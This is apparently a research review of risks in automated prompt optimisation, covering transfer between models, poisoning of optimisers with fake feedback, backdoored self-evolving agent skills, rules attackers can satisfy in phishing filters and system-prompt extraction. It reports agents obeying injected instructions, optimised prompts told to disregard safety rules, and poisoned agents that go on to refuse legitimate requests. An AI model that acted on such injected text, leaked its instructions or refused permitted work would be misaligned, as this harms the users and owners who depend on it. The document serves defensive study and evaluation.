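A shop might optimise its prompt on refund questions and then use it to answer questions from product manuals. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* shows how this can go wrong. Its author, Daniel Commey, wrote the prompts by hand, so the experiment doesn't test an optimiser, but an optimiser could easily propose similar additions.

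Commey tested five versions of a prompt on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with 30 cases for each of three jobs. In the extraction job, the model had to return data in JSON, a structured format, with no other text. In the document job, it had to cite its source and include the expected terms. In the third job, it had to follow instructions such as word counts and exact formats. A case passed only if it met every requirement.

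| Model and job | Baseline | Short reminder to follow instructions | Generic rules added to the user's message | Full "improved" system prompt | Guidance that protects each job's format and sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, extraction | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama, documents | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama, instructions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen, extraction | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
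| Qwen, documents | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen, instructions | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

Adding the generic rules raised Qwen's extraction passes from 4 to 22 but cut its document passes from 26 to 9. The total across all three jobs hardly changed, from 50 to 48 out of 90. An optimiser scored only on extraction would choose the full system prompt for Qwen, which loses 10 document cases. If it were scored on the total instead, it would choose the protective guidance, which still loses 5 document cases.

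The fall from 26 to 9 is unlikely to be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals (70–95% and 17–48%) don't overlap. Llama's fall from 19 to 16 could easily be chance. Each case ran only once, and many came from templates. The extraction gains look impressive partly because the baseline prompt was so bad at producing clean JSON. Commey presents the experiment as a demonstration that such trade-offs happen, not as an estimate of how common they are.

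### Rules that carried over

In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) found rules that did help on new tasks. Their agent, running on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, did simulated household chores in the text-based environment ALFWorld. They divided the text in front of the agent's instructions into four parts: role, strategy, output format and control rules, which cover when to retry, check or stop. GEPA then optimised either the whole text or one part at a time.

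Optimising the whole text left success on 134 test tasks unchanged at 64.2%. Optimising only the control rules raised it to 76.1%, with 22 tasks gained and 6 lost (p = 0.0046). The rules required the agent to skip an action that had already returned "Nothing happens", open closed containers before taking things out, confirm that it was holding an object before placing it, and stop once it had met the goal.

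The size of the gain is uncertain. With twice as many rollouts spent on the control rules, success was 72.4% and the gain was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that the other three parts have no value is also weak. At the smaller budget, GEPA ended up with no text for any of them, so those tests compared the original agent with itself. The results still differed by up to four tasks, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The control rules gained a net 16 tasks, so they probably did help.

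The test tasks were new, but the optimiser learned from a "balanced" set of 30 tasks, which suggests that it had already worked on every type. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless describe the gain as generalising across held-out types of task. The gains were largest for examining an object under a lamp (8 more successes out of 18) and cleaning an object before putting it away (7 more out of 31). Two other types each had one fewer success.

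The same optimiser produced both these rules and the lesson about the web server. Any household task can produce the message "Nothing happens", so the agent can recognise when the rule applies. The web-server lesson depends on a particular file. In the shop, "if the order lookup fails, try again before answering" should still be useful next year, while "parcels from the Leeds depot are a week late" will be wrong as soon as the depot catches up.

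The tasks differ too. ALFWorld's chores share the same actions and error messages, while Terminal-Bench's tasks have little in common, so even a well-written rule is less likely to apply to the next task. General rules aren't always available, either. When Nguyen and colleagues tried the same method on WebShop, a simulated online shop, GEPA found no control rule worth keeping.

### Measuring how broad a rule is

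Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, try to put the difference between broad and narrow rules into a formula. They study prompts that do well on new examples from the original source but badly on harder or related tasks. For a counting task, "list each item before counting" is broad, while "count tomatoes as vegetables" is narrow. Their measure of waste is

$$\mathcal{I}(p)=|p|_{\text{tok}}\,\big(1-\bar{s}(p)\big)$$

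where $|p|_{\text{tok}}$ is the prompt's length in tokens and $\bar{s}(p)$ is the average relevance of its rules to the inputs, from 0 to 1. A long prompt full of narrow rules scores worst.

TextReg doesn't calculate this number. It uses a language model to classify each piece of feedback as a general rule, a patch for one case or a matter of style, and keeps only the general rules. Further steps check whether edits have made the prompt longer or narrower. Fu and colleagues report accuracy up to 11.8% higher than TextGrad's on shifted tasks.

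However, a narrow rule can be important. If one conversation in a hundred touches on the fraud threshold, the instruction to keep it confidential has a relevance of about 0.01, so a method that removes narrow rules might delete it. Breadth is a reasonable test for lessons the optimiser has added, but not for instructions the owner wrote for rare cases.

Another remedy is to give the optimiser more varied examples. Shi and colleagues added inputs with typos and paraphrases to the training data. The resulting prompts did better than hand-written ones at simplifying such texts but worse at summarising them, so variety alone wasn't a reliable fix.

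Success on a narrow skill also doesn't guarantee success on the larger job. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) optimised prompts on chess puzzles and then had the models play up to ten moves against a strong chess program. The best prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite raised its puzzle score from 26.3% to 33.9%, but the model's moves in play improved only slightly on average, and the difference was not statistically significant. The same was true of the other two models tested this way, although both were checkmated less often.

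### Moving a prompt to another model

With the generic rules added, Qwen got 17 fewer document cases right, while Llama got three more right. Both models were given the same cases and the same added text, so the difference comes from the models.

Lesort and colleagues took the best chess prompt for each of seven models and ran it unchanged on the others. Of 49 such transfers, 31 raised the average score, 16 lowered it and 2 made no difference. Flash Lite's prompt, which had produced the largest gain on its own model, lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. They chose each prompt by its best single run on the same test puzzles, which probably inflates its score most on its own model.

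The prompt optimised for Jev 1.13 helped all seven other models. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, a higher score than any optimiser reached when run on DeepSeek directly. Jev can only choose from a list of legal moves, so its own gain can't have come from better formatting or fewer illegal moves. That may be why its prompt also helped the other models, though Lesort and colleagues did not test this.

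Other results range from small losses to smaller gains. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved optimised system prompts among 11 models on a test of logical inference. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4%, and about 90% of answers stayed the same. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), prompts distilled from a model's own reasoning raised its accuracy by an average of 3.5 points, compared with 1.3 for prompts from other models. The prompts from other models slightly lowered average accuracy on two of the four kinds of task. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) moved prompts from DeepSeek-V3 to Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1. The gains were mostly smaller, and a few scores fell below those of the original prompts.

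A prompt optimised for a different model can still beat one that a weaker optimiser made for the model in use. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) tested this on Qwen3.5-4B. Prompts that the paper's new method had optimised for three other vision models scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than the prompt TextGrad had optimised for Qwen3.5-4B. The new method's prompt for Qwen3.5-4B scored highest, at 75.0% against TextGrad's 70.3%.

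Some parts of a prompt may also transfer better than others. *APO-DD* (2026) optimised a system that sorts mixed-up chat messages into separate conversations, then moved it from Qwen3.5-9B to Gemma-4-12B-it. The optimised task instructions were still better than the originals in all but one configuration, where they were identical. The optimised chat layout did worse than the original in most configurations. A plausible explanation is that advice about the task is useful to many models, while the best way to present data depends more on the model.

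### New versions of the same model

Providers retire old model versions, so an owner may have to change models without wanting to. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested two standard, unoptimised prompts that ask a model whether a document is relevant to a search. After the move from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, one prompt lost 28.0% of the judgments it had previously got right and the other lost 11.5%. With smaller updates, the prompt that had lost 11.5% was usually the less stable one, so neither was safer in general.

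*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that model updates could raise overall accuracy while making some previously correct answers wrong. No single signal, such as the new model's confidence, predicted these errors across all the tasks.

### Losing accuracy and losing a constraint

The transfer experiments described so far measured accuracy. The shop also needs to know whether a new model will still check the order and keep the fraud threshold confidential. Accuracy on refund questions doesn't show this, because an assistant can make the right decision and reveal the threshold in the same reply.

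*AEGIS* (2025) tested a prompt on other models after an optimiser had developed it for GPT-4.1-mini. The prompt instructs a model to detect prompt injections, which are texts that try to override a model's instructions. The table shows the share of attacks that each model detected with the starting prompt and with the optimised one.

| Model | Starting prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (used for optimisation) | 8% | 84% |
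| GPT-4.1-nano | 1% | 15% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 62% | 98% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 4% | 39% |

The optimised prompt improved detection for every model. But an owner who relied on the 84% and switched to GPT-4.1-nano to save money would miss 85% of the attacks. The two weakest results came from the smaller, cheaper models, so limited ability may explain more of the difference than the prompt's close fit to GPT-4.1-mini.

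Output constraints can survive a change of model. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) used a program to shorten the worked examples in prompts as far as possible, then measured how well other models kept to the required constraints. Prompts shortened on gemma-2-9b-it averaged 96.7% across five other models, and those shortened on Mistral-Small-24B averaged 88.8%. Prompts shortened on some other models transferred much less well. The program was designed to shorten prompts, not to raise a score, so these figures are only a partial guide to how prompts from an optimiser like GEPA would transfer.

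*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) also found small differences, though it studied agents' rules rather than optimised prompts. When users pressured the agents to break their rules, three models still followed them in 93.8% to 97.1% of cases. Even a three-point difference could matter for the fraud threshold, since a customer who learns the threshold once can reuse it and pass it on.

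If the prompt fails on the new model, the owner can optimise it again. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the company Tursio took a couple of months to adapt its prompts to a new model the first time, and a couple of weeks with a more structured process. Automating this brings back the risk of losing instructions. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) warns that updates driven only by the new model's errors can quickly overwrite "load-bearing instructions".

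## How can an attacker manipulate an optimised prompt?

The shop's optimiser accidentally deleted the order check because promising immediate refunds raised the score. A fraudster who wants refunds on ineligible orders could attack at either of two stages. While the optimiser is running, the fraudster can plant conversations or scores that steer the next prompt in their favour, but only if the optimiser learns from data that outsiders can influence. Once the prompt is in use, the fraudster needs only access to the chat to work out which signs get a customer treated as honest, and then imitate them.

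### Getting at the optimiser

Most optimisers learn from queries (the messages users send) and feedback (the scores or comments on the answers). Feedback poisoning means corrupting those scores or comments. Anyone can send the shop a message, and if the satisfaction score comes from a rating that customers click at the end of a chat, anyone can supply feedback too. If the score comes from a judge model that another company hosts, the attacker would have to compromise that company's service.

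Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compared these routes in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* Their attacker can't change the model's weights or the optimiser's code, but controls some of the queries and, in some experiments, the scores. They point out that a company may optimise on customer conversations that its staff can't read for privacy reasons, so nobody would notice any that an attacker had planted.

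The experiments used HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, with 100 requests for optimisation and 300 for testing. GPT-4.1 both answered the requests and revised the prompt, which began as a single sentence telling it to be helpful. Most runs used TextGrad and went like this:

1. Take 10 of the training requests and have the model answer them under the current prompt.
2. Have a separate scoring model rate each answer, by default for helpfulness.
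3. Show the requests, answers and scores to the revising model, which writes a new prompt intended to be more helpful.
4. Measure the attack success rate (ASR), the share of the 300 test requests that the model fulfils under the new prompt.
5. Repeat for 50 steps.

Zhao and colleagues summarise each run by

$$\Delta\mathrm{ASR}=\max(\mathrm{ASR}_1,\dots,\mathrm{ASR}_N)-\mathrm{ASR}_0$$

where $\mathrm{ASR}_0$ is the rate under the original prompt and $N$ is the number of steps. They use the maximum because an owner might stop the optimiser at any step, and there is no agreed number of steps to run.

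| Condition | Starting ASR | Highest ASR | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries, helpfulness scores | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Harmful queries, correctness scores | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Harmful queries, corrupted scores | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| The same with the Trace optimiser | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Fake feedback in queries, helpfulness scores | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Fake feedback in queries, correctness scores | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
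| Fake feedback, with 10% of queries from HarmBench | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Fake feedback, with query boundaries marked | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

(Some of the changes differ by 0.01 from the rates beside them because of rounding.)

### Harmful queries and the choice of score

Harmful queries alone did no damage when the optimiser used helpfulness scores. The maximum change across the 50 prompts was −0.02, so all of them fulfilled fewer harmful requests than the original. After the first batch of harmful requests, the revising model rewrote the prompt to put safety first, although it had been told only to improve helpfulness.

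Zhao and colleagues suspected that the helpfulness score also measured harmlessness, so they repeated the run with the same scoring model's correctness rating. The change was 0.18. With another scoring model, meant to isolate helpfulness, it was 0.16. A plausible explanation is that an accurate answer to a dangerous question can score highly for correctness, while a refusal contains little to mark, so optimising for correctness could favour prompts that produce fewer refusals.

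In these runs, the owner's choice of metric alone determined whether the same harmful queries did damage, even though nobody tampered with the scores. This resembles the accidental metric errors described earlier, except that here an attacker decides how often the optimiser encounters them.

The invented refund figures illustrate the effect of that control. When 10% of conversations involved ineligible orders, the prompt that promised refunds at once led the careful prompt by 10 points. If fraudsters sent enough messages to raise that share to 30%, they would roughly double the lead without changing the judge. Assuming the judge kept making the same mistakes, the prompt that promised refunds would score about 86% and the careful prompt about 65%.

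### Corrupting the scores

Next, the experimenters replaced the helpfulness scores with harmfulness scores. The revising model was still instructed to make the prompt more helpful, and it received only numbers, with no direct indication that a high number now meant a harmful answer. The highest ASR was 0.54, and the worst prompt included an instruction to disregard safety rules. Trace, an optimiser that works from a structured record of each run, reached almost the same peak ASR, so the weakness isn't unique to TextGrad.

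To get this much access, an attacker would have to control the scoring service or the people who label the answers. That is harder than sending messages, but the owner would see only numbers, with little sign that anyone had tampered with them. Zhao and colleagues suggest, as future work, scoring answers with several independent metrics and investigating large disagreements. This would help the shop only if the metrics missed different errors. Two judges that can't see the order database, for example, would probably both give a false promise a high score.

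An attacker could use written feedback to ask for a specific change to the prompt, which isn't possible with numerical feedback. But a written comment is also easier for the owner to recognise as suspicious, if somebody reads it.

### Fake feedback in a customer's message

The most worrying of these attacks needs no access to the scorer. The attacker adds text that looks like a score to each message, with high scores for requests that are likely to produce harmful answers and low scores for the others. The attacker can identify the harmful requests by first testing them on the public system. The real scores are unchanged, but the revising model processes messages, answers and scores as one text, so it can treat the attacker's scores as real feedback.

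With helpfulness scores, this raised the change from −0.02 to 0.23. The resulting prompt included an instruction to refuse less often. With correctness scores, the change was 0.48, the same as when the attacker controlled the scores outright.

Zhao and colleagues call this a strong compounding effect, but the figures look closer to simple addition. Compared with the first run, correctness scoring adds 0.20 and fake feedback adds 0.25, which together would give a change of 0.43. The observed change of 0.48 is only slightly higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Either way, an owner with a poorly chosen metric may be as exposed to a customer with a chat window as to someone who has broken into the scorer.

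Fake feedback slightly lowered the genuine helpfulness scores, which averaged 0.57 over the run, compared with 0.61 in the run without it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such a decline could warn an owner of an attack. But an owner under attack has no clean run for comparison, and 0.57 is still above the starting score of 0.55. GEPA's rule of keeping only revisions that score higher might therefore let such a prompt through, since the rule is based on the genuine score and includes no separate measure of harm.

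### Marking where a message ends

Zhao and colleagues' defence, which they call highlighting, puts a marker at the start and end of every query so that the revising model can tell that any score inside it came from the user. Highlighting cut the change in ASR from 0.23 to 0.07 and returned the average helpfulness score to 0.61. They say it has almost no downside, because it adds only a few tokens.

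The defence is easy enough to add that any owner who optimises on customers' messages should use it. But even with the defence, the highest ASR was 0.15, about twice the starting rate, whereas harmful queries without fake feedback had made the system slightly safer. The markers also can't help if the scores are corrupt or the metric rewards harmful answers. Zhao and colleagues' main comparison tested the defence with helpfulness scores rather than correctness scores, and the attack was already weaker with helpfulness scores.

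An attacker who knows about the markers might also imitate them, so that the fake score appears to be outside the message. Software can make this harder by removing imitation markers from incoming text, or by keeping messages and scores in separate fields until the revising model reads them. But the model still has to read both, and a language model has no strict barrier between text it should learn from and text it should only examine.

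### How much the figures can bear

The maximum over 50 steps exaggerates small changes. If the true rate stayed at 7% and every step used a fresh sample of 300 requests, the highest of 50 readings would be about 3 points too high on average. All the steps used the same 300 requests, so the bias is probably smaller. It can't explain a rise to 0.54, but it makes the 0.07 that remains after the defence harder to interpret.

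The maximum also shows the worst moment in a run, which may be untypical. In the runs with corrupted scores, the optimiser's own score measured harm, and it averaged 0.18 for TextGrad and 0.08 for Trace. Trace's ASR peaked at 0.53, but its average harm score was no higher than its starting value, so most of its prompts were probably about as safe as the original. The averages and peaks may come from different requests, so they aren't strictly comparable.

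An owner who stopped Trace at a random step might have avoided the most harmful prompt, but one who kept the highest-scoring prompt would not, because the corrupted scorer gives the most harmful prompt the highest score. The maximum harm across steps is therefore a fair summary of that attack. It is a less fair summary of the fake-feedback attack, where the scorer is not corrupted and the most harmful prompt may not have the highest score.

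Zhao and colleagues also report the share of steps at which ASR rose. It was 49% in the first run, where nothing went wrong, and 44% with fake feedback, so by this measure the attacked run looks safer than the one without an attack. Counting increases without considering their size seems to be a poor way to detect this kind of damage.

In the default set-up every training query was harmful, which no ordinary business would see. The version with 10% harmful queries is more realistic, so its result matters most for the shop. Zhao and colleagues compare its ASR change of 0.10 with the −0.02 from the first run, in which all the queries were harmful and none carried fake feedback. The two runs therefore differ in both the share of harmful queries and the presence of fake feedback. In the first run the harmful queries prompted the optimiser to add safety instructions, so a mostly harmless mixture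 might raise ASR even without fake feedback. Without a run on the same mixture with no fake feedback, we can't rule out that some of the 0.10 is the ordinary effect of optimising for helpfulness. Even 10% is also a lot of planted messages for a shop with thousands of conversations a month.

The main results also come from one model, released in April 2025, and are reported as a single figure for each condition, with no range over repeated runs. They show that these attacks can work, but are weak evidence of how often the attacks would succeed against a newer model or an optimiser that tests each revision before accepting it.

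### One bad contributor to a shared prompt

The closest follow-up, *CPInj* (Liao, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2026), tests a different attack, on a prompt that several organisations optimise together. Each participant improves the prompt on its own data with TextGrad and sends the result to a central server. The server merges the prompts, usually by summarising them, and sends the merged version back for another round. The shops in a chain could use this to share what they have learned without sharing customers' messages.

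In the main experiment, one of three participants was malicious and used TextGrad to write a prompt meant to cause subtle mistakes, survive the merging and look like an ordinary revision. After three rounds, GPT-4o's accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, was 51%, compared with 71% without an attacker. The attack lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 72% to 17% and Qwen3-32B's from 81% to 18%. It had much less effect on some other tasks, including a set of competition mathematics problems on which GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 67% to 64%.

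(These are losses of accuracy. Liao and colleagues also report an "attack success rate", but they define it as the share of answers that change from right to wrong, so it isn't comparable with the HarmBench figures.)

Repeated rewriting gave some protection against cruder attacks. Two existing methods, which append fixed disruptive text to a prompt, often had little effect. GPT-4o's accuracy on PubMedQA was 69% with one and 74% with the other. Summarising tends to drop text that doesn't fit, which is harmful when it removes the owner's line about the fraud threshold but useful when it removes an attacker's text. The new attack avoided this by checking at each revision whether its instruction would survive compression and reordering.

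Four detectors that inspect each participant's prompt before merging helped only in some cases. On PubMedQA, they brought Gemini's accuracy back to between 28% and 43%. On the competition mathematics problems, one of them lowered Gemini's accuracy from 44% to 27%. Liao and colleagues' defence rebuilds the merged prompt around the original task description and removes anything that doesn't serve it. It restored GPT-4o to its normal level or better on three of five tasks, but left Gemini at 47% on PubMedQA.

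The attack's effect depended heavily on its settings. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, giving equal weight to the attacker's six goals left accuracy at 75%, while giving more weight to persistence lowered it to 14%. A careless attacker might therefore achieve very little. A third is also a large share of participants to be malicious, although Liao and colleagues report that the attack still lowered accuracy when only one in fifteen was.

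### Agents that write their own rules

Some agents revise their own instructions during normal use, with no separate optimisation run. *Zombie Agents* (2026) explains that a malicious message affects only one session in a conventional agent, but an agent that turns its experience into lasting notes can carry the effect into later sessions. The step that writes the notes therefore becomes the main target. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that such agents tend to keep whatever proves useful. A planted entry that improves results in the short term may therefore survive many updates.

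Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, attacked SED, a defence that writes its own security rules. When an agent does something harmful, a judge model flags the episode, a second model writes a rule to prevent a repeat, and SED applies the rule in later tasks. Noor and Jiang hid an instruction in content the agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel on a simulated version of Slack, the workplace chat service. The agent obeyed, and SED correctly flagged this as harmful, but it often wrote a rule against adding people to channels in general, even though the fault was obeying an instruction from untrusted content.

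After one such episode, the agent completed 18 of 50 legitimate requests to invite or add people, compared with all 50 without the episode. In a second batch of poisoned runs it completed 52%, so the size of the effect varies, but all ten poisoned runs in each batch refused at least one legitimate request. Unrelated tasks were unaffected, and SED still blocked the original attack.

SED had made a rule too broad, as a prompt optimiser can, but here the attacker supplied the example it learned from. In the shop's case, an attacker could stage a fraud that teaches the assistant to refuse all refunds on gift cards. A satisfaction score would probably count against such a rule, because refused customers give low marks. SED learns only from episodes that its judge labels harmful, so nothing rewards it for keeping its rules narrow.

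Noor and Jiang tried two remedies. Showing the rule-writing model a similar but legitimate request raised success from 52% to 82%. Testing each new rule on automatically generated legitimate requests, and rewriting it if it was too broad, raised success to 88%. With another agent model, gpt-oss-120b, the first remedy worked better, raising success from 44% to 72%, compared with 60% for the second. In some of the remaining failures, the rule was correct but the agent applied it too cautiously.

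The attack works only if the agent first follows the hidden instruction. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 each ignored it in all 16 attempts, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also resisted, so SED had nothing to learn from. Noor and Jiang also planted ten false reports of harmful actions in the agent's tool results, and the judge accepted none of them. This is more encouraging than the result for GPT-4.1, which fake scores misled. The judge could check the reports against what the agent had done, whereas TextGrad's revising model had two conflicting scores and no independent way to tell which was real. The models also differ, so the design may not fully explain the better result.

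Other attacks make the agent store something that serves the attacker. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack that influences the task records from which an agent writes its own skills (reusable instructions for particular jobs). The attacker wants a skill that misbehaves only when a chosen trigger appears, so ordinary tests would probably miss it.

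In *EVOMAL* (2026), coding agents found a malicious skill, imitated it and saved the imitation as their own work. The attack's success rate ranged from 20.3% to 41.8% across six models. Deleting the planted skills didn't end the infection, because the agents' copies remained and spread it.

In *EVOMAL*, a fixed instruction in the system prompt cut the attack success rate to 6.7% or less without significantly reducing task completion. An owner who relied on such an instruction would have to stop the optimiser from editing it, as with the line about the fraud threshold.

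### Satisfying the finished prompt's rule

An attacker who can't influence the optimiser can still look for weaknesses in the prompt it produces. An optimiser searches for signals that separate good cases from bad ones in its examples, and the prompt it selects may tell the model to rely on one of them. If an outsider can easily produce that signal, the rule works only until somebody notices it. An attacker could guess the rule, find it by trial and error, or extract the prompt (see the next section).

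*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) measured this with assistants that decide whether it is safe to open a link in an email. Litvak wrote and refined the prompts by hand over three rounds, so his results show the effect of such a rule, but not how often an automatic optimiser would find one. The benchmark had 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 legitimate ones. A language model wrote the email text, but the phishing links came from lists of real attacks. Eleven models each judged all 2,000 emails under each of ten prompts, for a total of 220,000 judgments.

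The refined prompts relied mainly on whether the sender's address and the link used the same internet domain. The two domains matched in 98.4% of the legitimate emails and differed in most of the phishing emails. With the best of these prompts, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of phishing emails and wrongly blocked 3.8% of legitimate ones. It had caught an average of 32.8% of phishing emails with the six ordinary prompts.

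An attacker can defeat the comparison by registering a domain, for about $10 a year, and using it for both the address and the link. The benchmark contained 73 such emails. The table shows the average share of phishing emails that the eleven models caught.

| Prompt | Other phishing | Phishing with matching domains |
|---|---|---|
| Bare task, no rule | 54.9% | 81.2% |
| General instruction to be cautious | 93.1% | 96.6% |
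| Compare the domains | 84.6% | 43.1% |
| Compare the domains, with a warning about deceptive content | 92.4% | 46.5% |

In the last column, the models caught 81.2% of these 73 emails without the rule and 43.1% with it. They could recognise most of the emails as phishing, but the rule in the prompt made them miss many that they would otherwise have caught.

The damage varied widely between models. GPT-4o-mini caught 98.7% of other phishing emails but only 30.1% of those with matching domains, while GPT-5.2 caught 87.9% and 47.9%. Qwen3 235B barely changed, at 97.1% and 94.5%. Litvak attributes this to the model checking other signals even when the prompt emphasised one. Only 73 emails had matching domains, so each model's figure for them could be off by 10 to 12 points, which is far too little to explain the largest gaps. All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, and Litvak left out the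 slower reasoning models, which might be harder to mislead.

An optimiser would have chosen the bad rule because it did much better on the benchmark overall. It raised the catch rate for phishing emails from about 57% to about 82%, and blocked about 8% of legitimate email, compared with 23% for the bare task. The rule nearly halved the catch rate on the matching emails, but these were only 73 of the 1,000 phishing emails. An attacker who learned the rule could make every phishing email match in the same way.

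Litvak also examined the 457 answers in which models let these emails through under the simpler domain prompt. Of these, 281 were long enough to contain reasoning, and he says that 98% of those cited the matching domains as evidence of legitimacy. However, the search behind that figure also counted phrases such as "no red flags", and his breakdown gives 65% for matching domains. Roughly a tenth of the longer answers mentioned something odd, such as a strange path in the link, but dismissed it because the domains matched.

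The general instruction to be cautious was the most robust prompt in the table, but it wrongly blocked 57% of legitimate email. Cautious prompts look good in any comparison that counts only missed attacks. The same caveat applies to Litvak's "Instruction Specificity Paradox", in which narrow rules made already careful models catch less phishing. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 94.6% of phishing under the ordinary prompts and 90.9% under its best refined one, but the share of legitimate email it wrongly blocked fell from 81.2% to 7.1%, which most users would consider an excellent trade.

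### Repairing the rule

One repair is to tell the model that matching domains are not enough. Litvak tested a prompt that kept the comparison but let the model block an email if anything else looked wrong. GPT-4o-mini then caught 76.7% of the emails with matching domains, up from 30.1%, and blocked 8.2% of legitimate email. With the same prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 95.9% but blocked 67.6% of legitimate email.

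Litvak then took ten emails that had fooled three models under this repaired prompt and retested them on the same three. Two of the models let nine through and the third let seven through. Because he had picked emails that had already fooled all three, this mostly shows that models repeat their mistakes, though he regards it as strong evidence of a ceiling on what prompts can do. With the repaired prompt, other models caught 98.6% of the 73 emails but also blocked between 36% and 80% of legitimate email. Prompts can therefore stop these attacks, but none of the models did so without blocking an unacceptable share of legitimate email.

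Litvak's explanation of the remaining errors is more convincing than the test. The repaired prompt had the models check whether the domain was well known, whether the email asked for something sensitive, and whether the context was plausible. An attacker can easily satisfy the last two because they write the email. The models could judge the first only from the domain name, and GPT-4o-mini described one attacker's domain as "established". Litvak recommends giving the assistant facts that the sender doesn't control, such as the domain's age or a list of known contacts, though he didn't test this.

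The same reasoning applies to refunds. Suppose genuine customers in the shop's examples usually give an order number and a delivery date, and the optimiser adds a rule to trust anyone who gives both. The rule may sort last month's conversations very well, but a fraudster can type a number and a date just as easily. The owner's original instruction to check the order is harder for a fraudster to satisfy, because the assistant has to look in a database that customers can't edit.

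## Are optimised prompts easier to extract?

Prompt extraction means recovering all or part of a hidden prompt from a system's outputs. A fraudster who suspects that the refund assistant trusts anyone with an order number and a delivery date can test the idea with a few messages, but getting the assistant to reveal its prompt may be quicker. Optimisation could plausibly make some prompts easier to extract, but nearly all the evidence comes from prompts that had not been automatically optimised.

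### Three ways to steal a prompt

*Why Are My Prompts Leaked?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) defines several degrees of success in extracting a prompt. In verbatim extraction, the model's reply contains the whole prompt, word for word. In fragment extraction, the reply contains a run of consecutive tokens from the prompt, such as twelve. A "fuzzy" measure lies between the two and counts any reply that matches a set share of the prompt.

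Functional reconstruction gives the thief a different prompt that makes a model behave much as the hidden one does. Liang and colleagues call this soft extraction, and count it as a success if

$$\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m(y_i)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m(y'_i)\right|\le\delta$$

Here $y_i$ is the output for test input $i$ under the hidden prompt, $y'_i$ is the output under the thief's prompt, $m$ scores an output, and $\delta$ is the tolerance. Because the formula compares averages, two prompts can pass the test and still produce different answers to many individual questions.

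A thief can attempt functional reconstruction even if the prompt never leaks. A rival shop could collect the assistant's answers through the chat window and ask another model to guess the prompt, as in the first steps of the search for evil twins. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) also cites work that recovers prompts from next-token probabilities, the model's estimates of which token comes next. An ordinary customer can't see these probabilities.

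The fraudster needs only the fragment of the prompt that contains the £200 threshold. A reconstruction of the prompt could be enough for a rival who wants a good refund assistant, even though it would probably leave out the threshold.

These measures can give very different results for the same replies. In *PSM*, Jawad and Brunel (2025) sent polite requests to GPT-5-mini under 30 undefended system prompts. The rate of near-verbatim copies was 0%, but a judge model found a paraphrase of the prompt 54% of the time.

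### How often prompts leak now

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 1,200 live applications, 200 on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and Quora's Poe. In total, 1,064 applications leaked their prompts, with rates ranging from 81.0% to 93.5% by platform.

The researchers couldn't compare the outputs with the real prompts, which were secret. They counted a leak if the developer confirmed it, or if at least 7 out of 10 repeats of a query gave consistent content and two researchers agreed that it was the prompt. A model could in principle generate the same plausible but false prompt seven times, so the second test may overcount leaks.

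About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions not to reveal the prompt. Nobody knows how many of the 136 applications that didn't leak also had them, so we can't tell how much the instructions helped. But even if all 136 had them, about 80% of the applications with such instructions leaked.

Yang and colleagues attribute this to "attention drift". As the model starts its reply, it gives less weight to the defensive instruction and more to the attacker's message. They call this drift a root cause in their introduction, but in their list of contributions they claim only that it is closely associated with successful attacks.

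*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used the strictest measure of extraction, an identical copy of the whole prompt. Two automated attacks extracted identical copies of 73% to 95% of prompts on GPT-2, Falcon3, LLaMA 3.2 and Qwen2.5. These are small or old open models, and the prompts came from a popular public collection that the models may have seen in training, so the figures are a poor guide to how easily a private prompt could be extracted from a leading model.

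Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) report the broadest test of current models in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*. They gave each of 363 models a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a person, then tried to obtain the code, and a single exact copy counted as a success. The agent succeeded with 296 models and failed with 50, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. The other 17 were unusable for the test.

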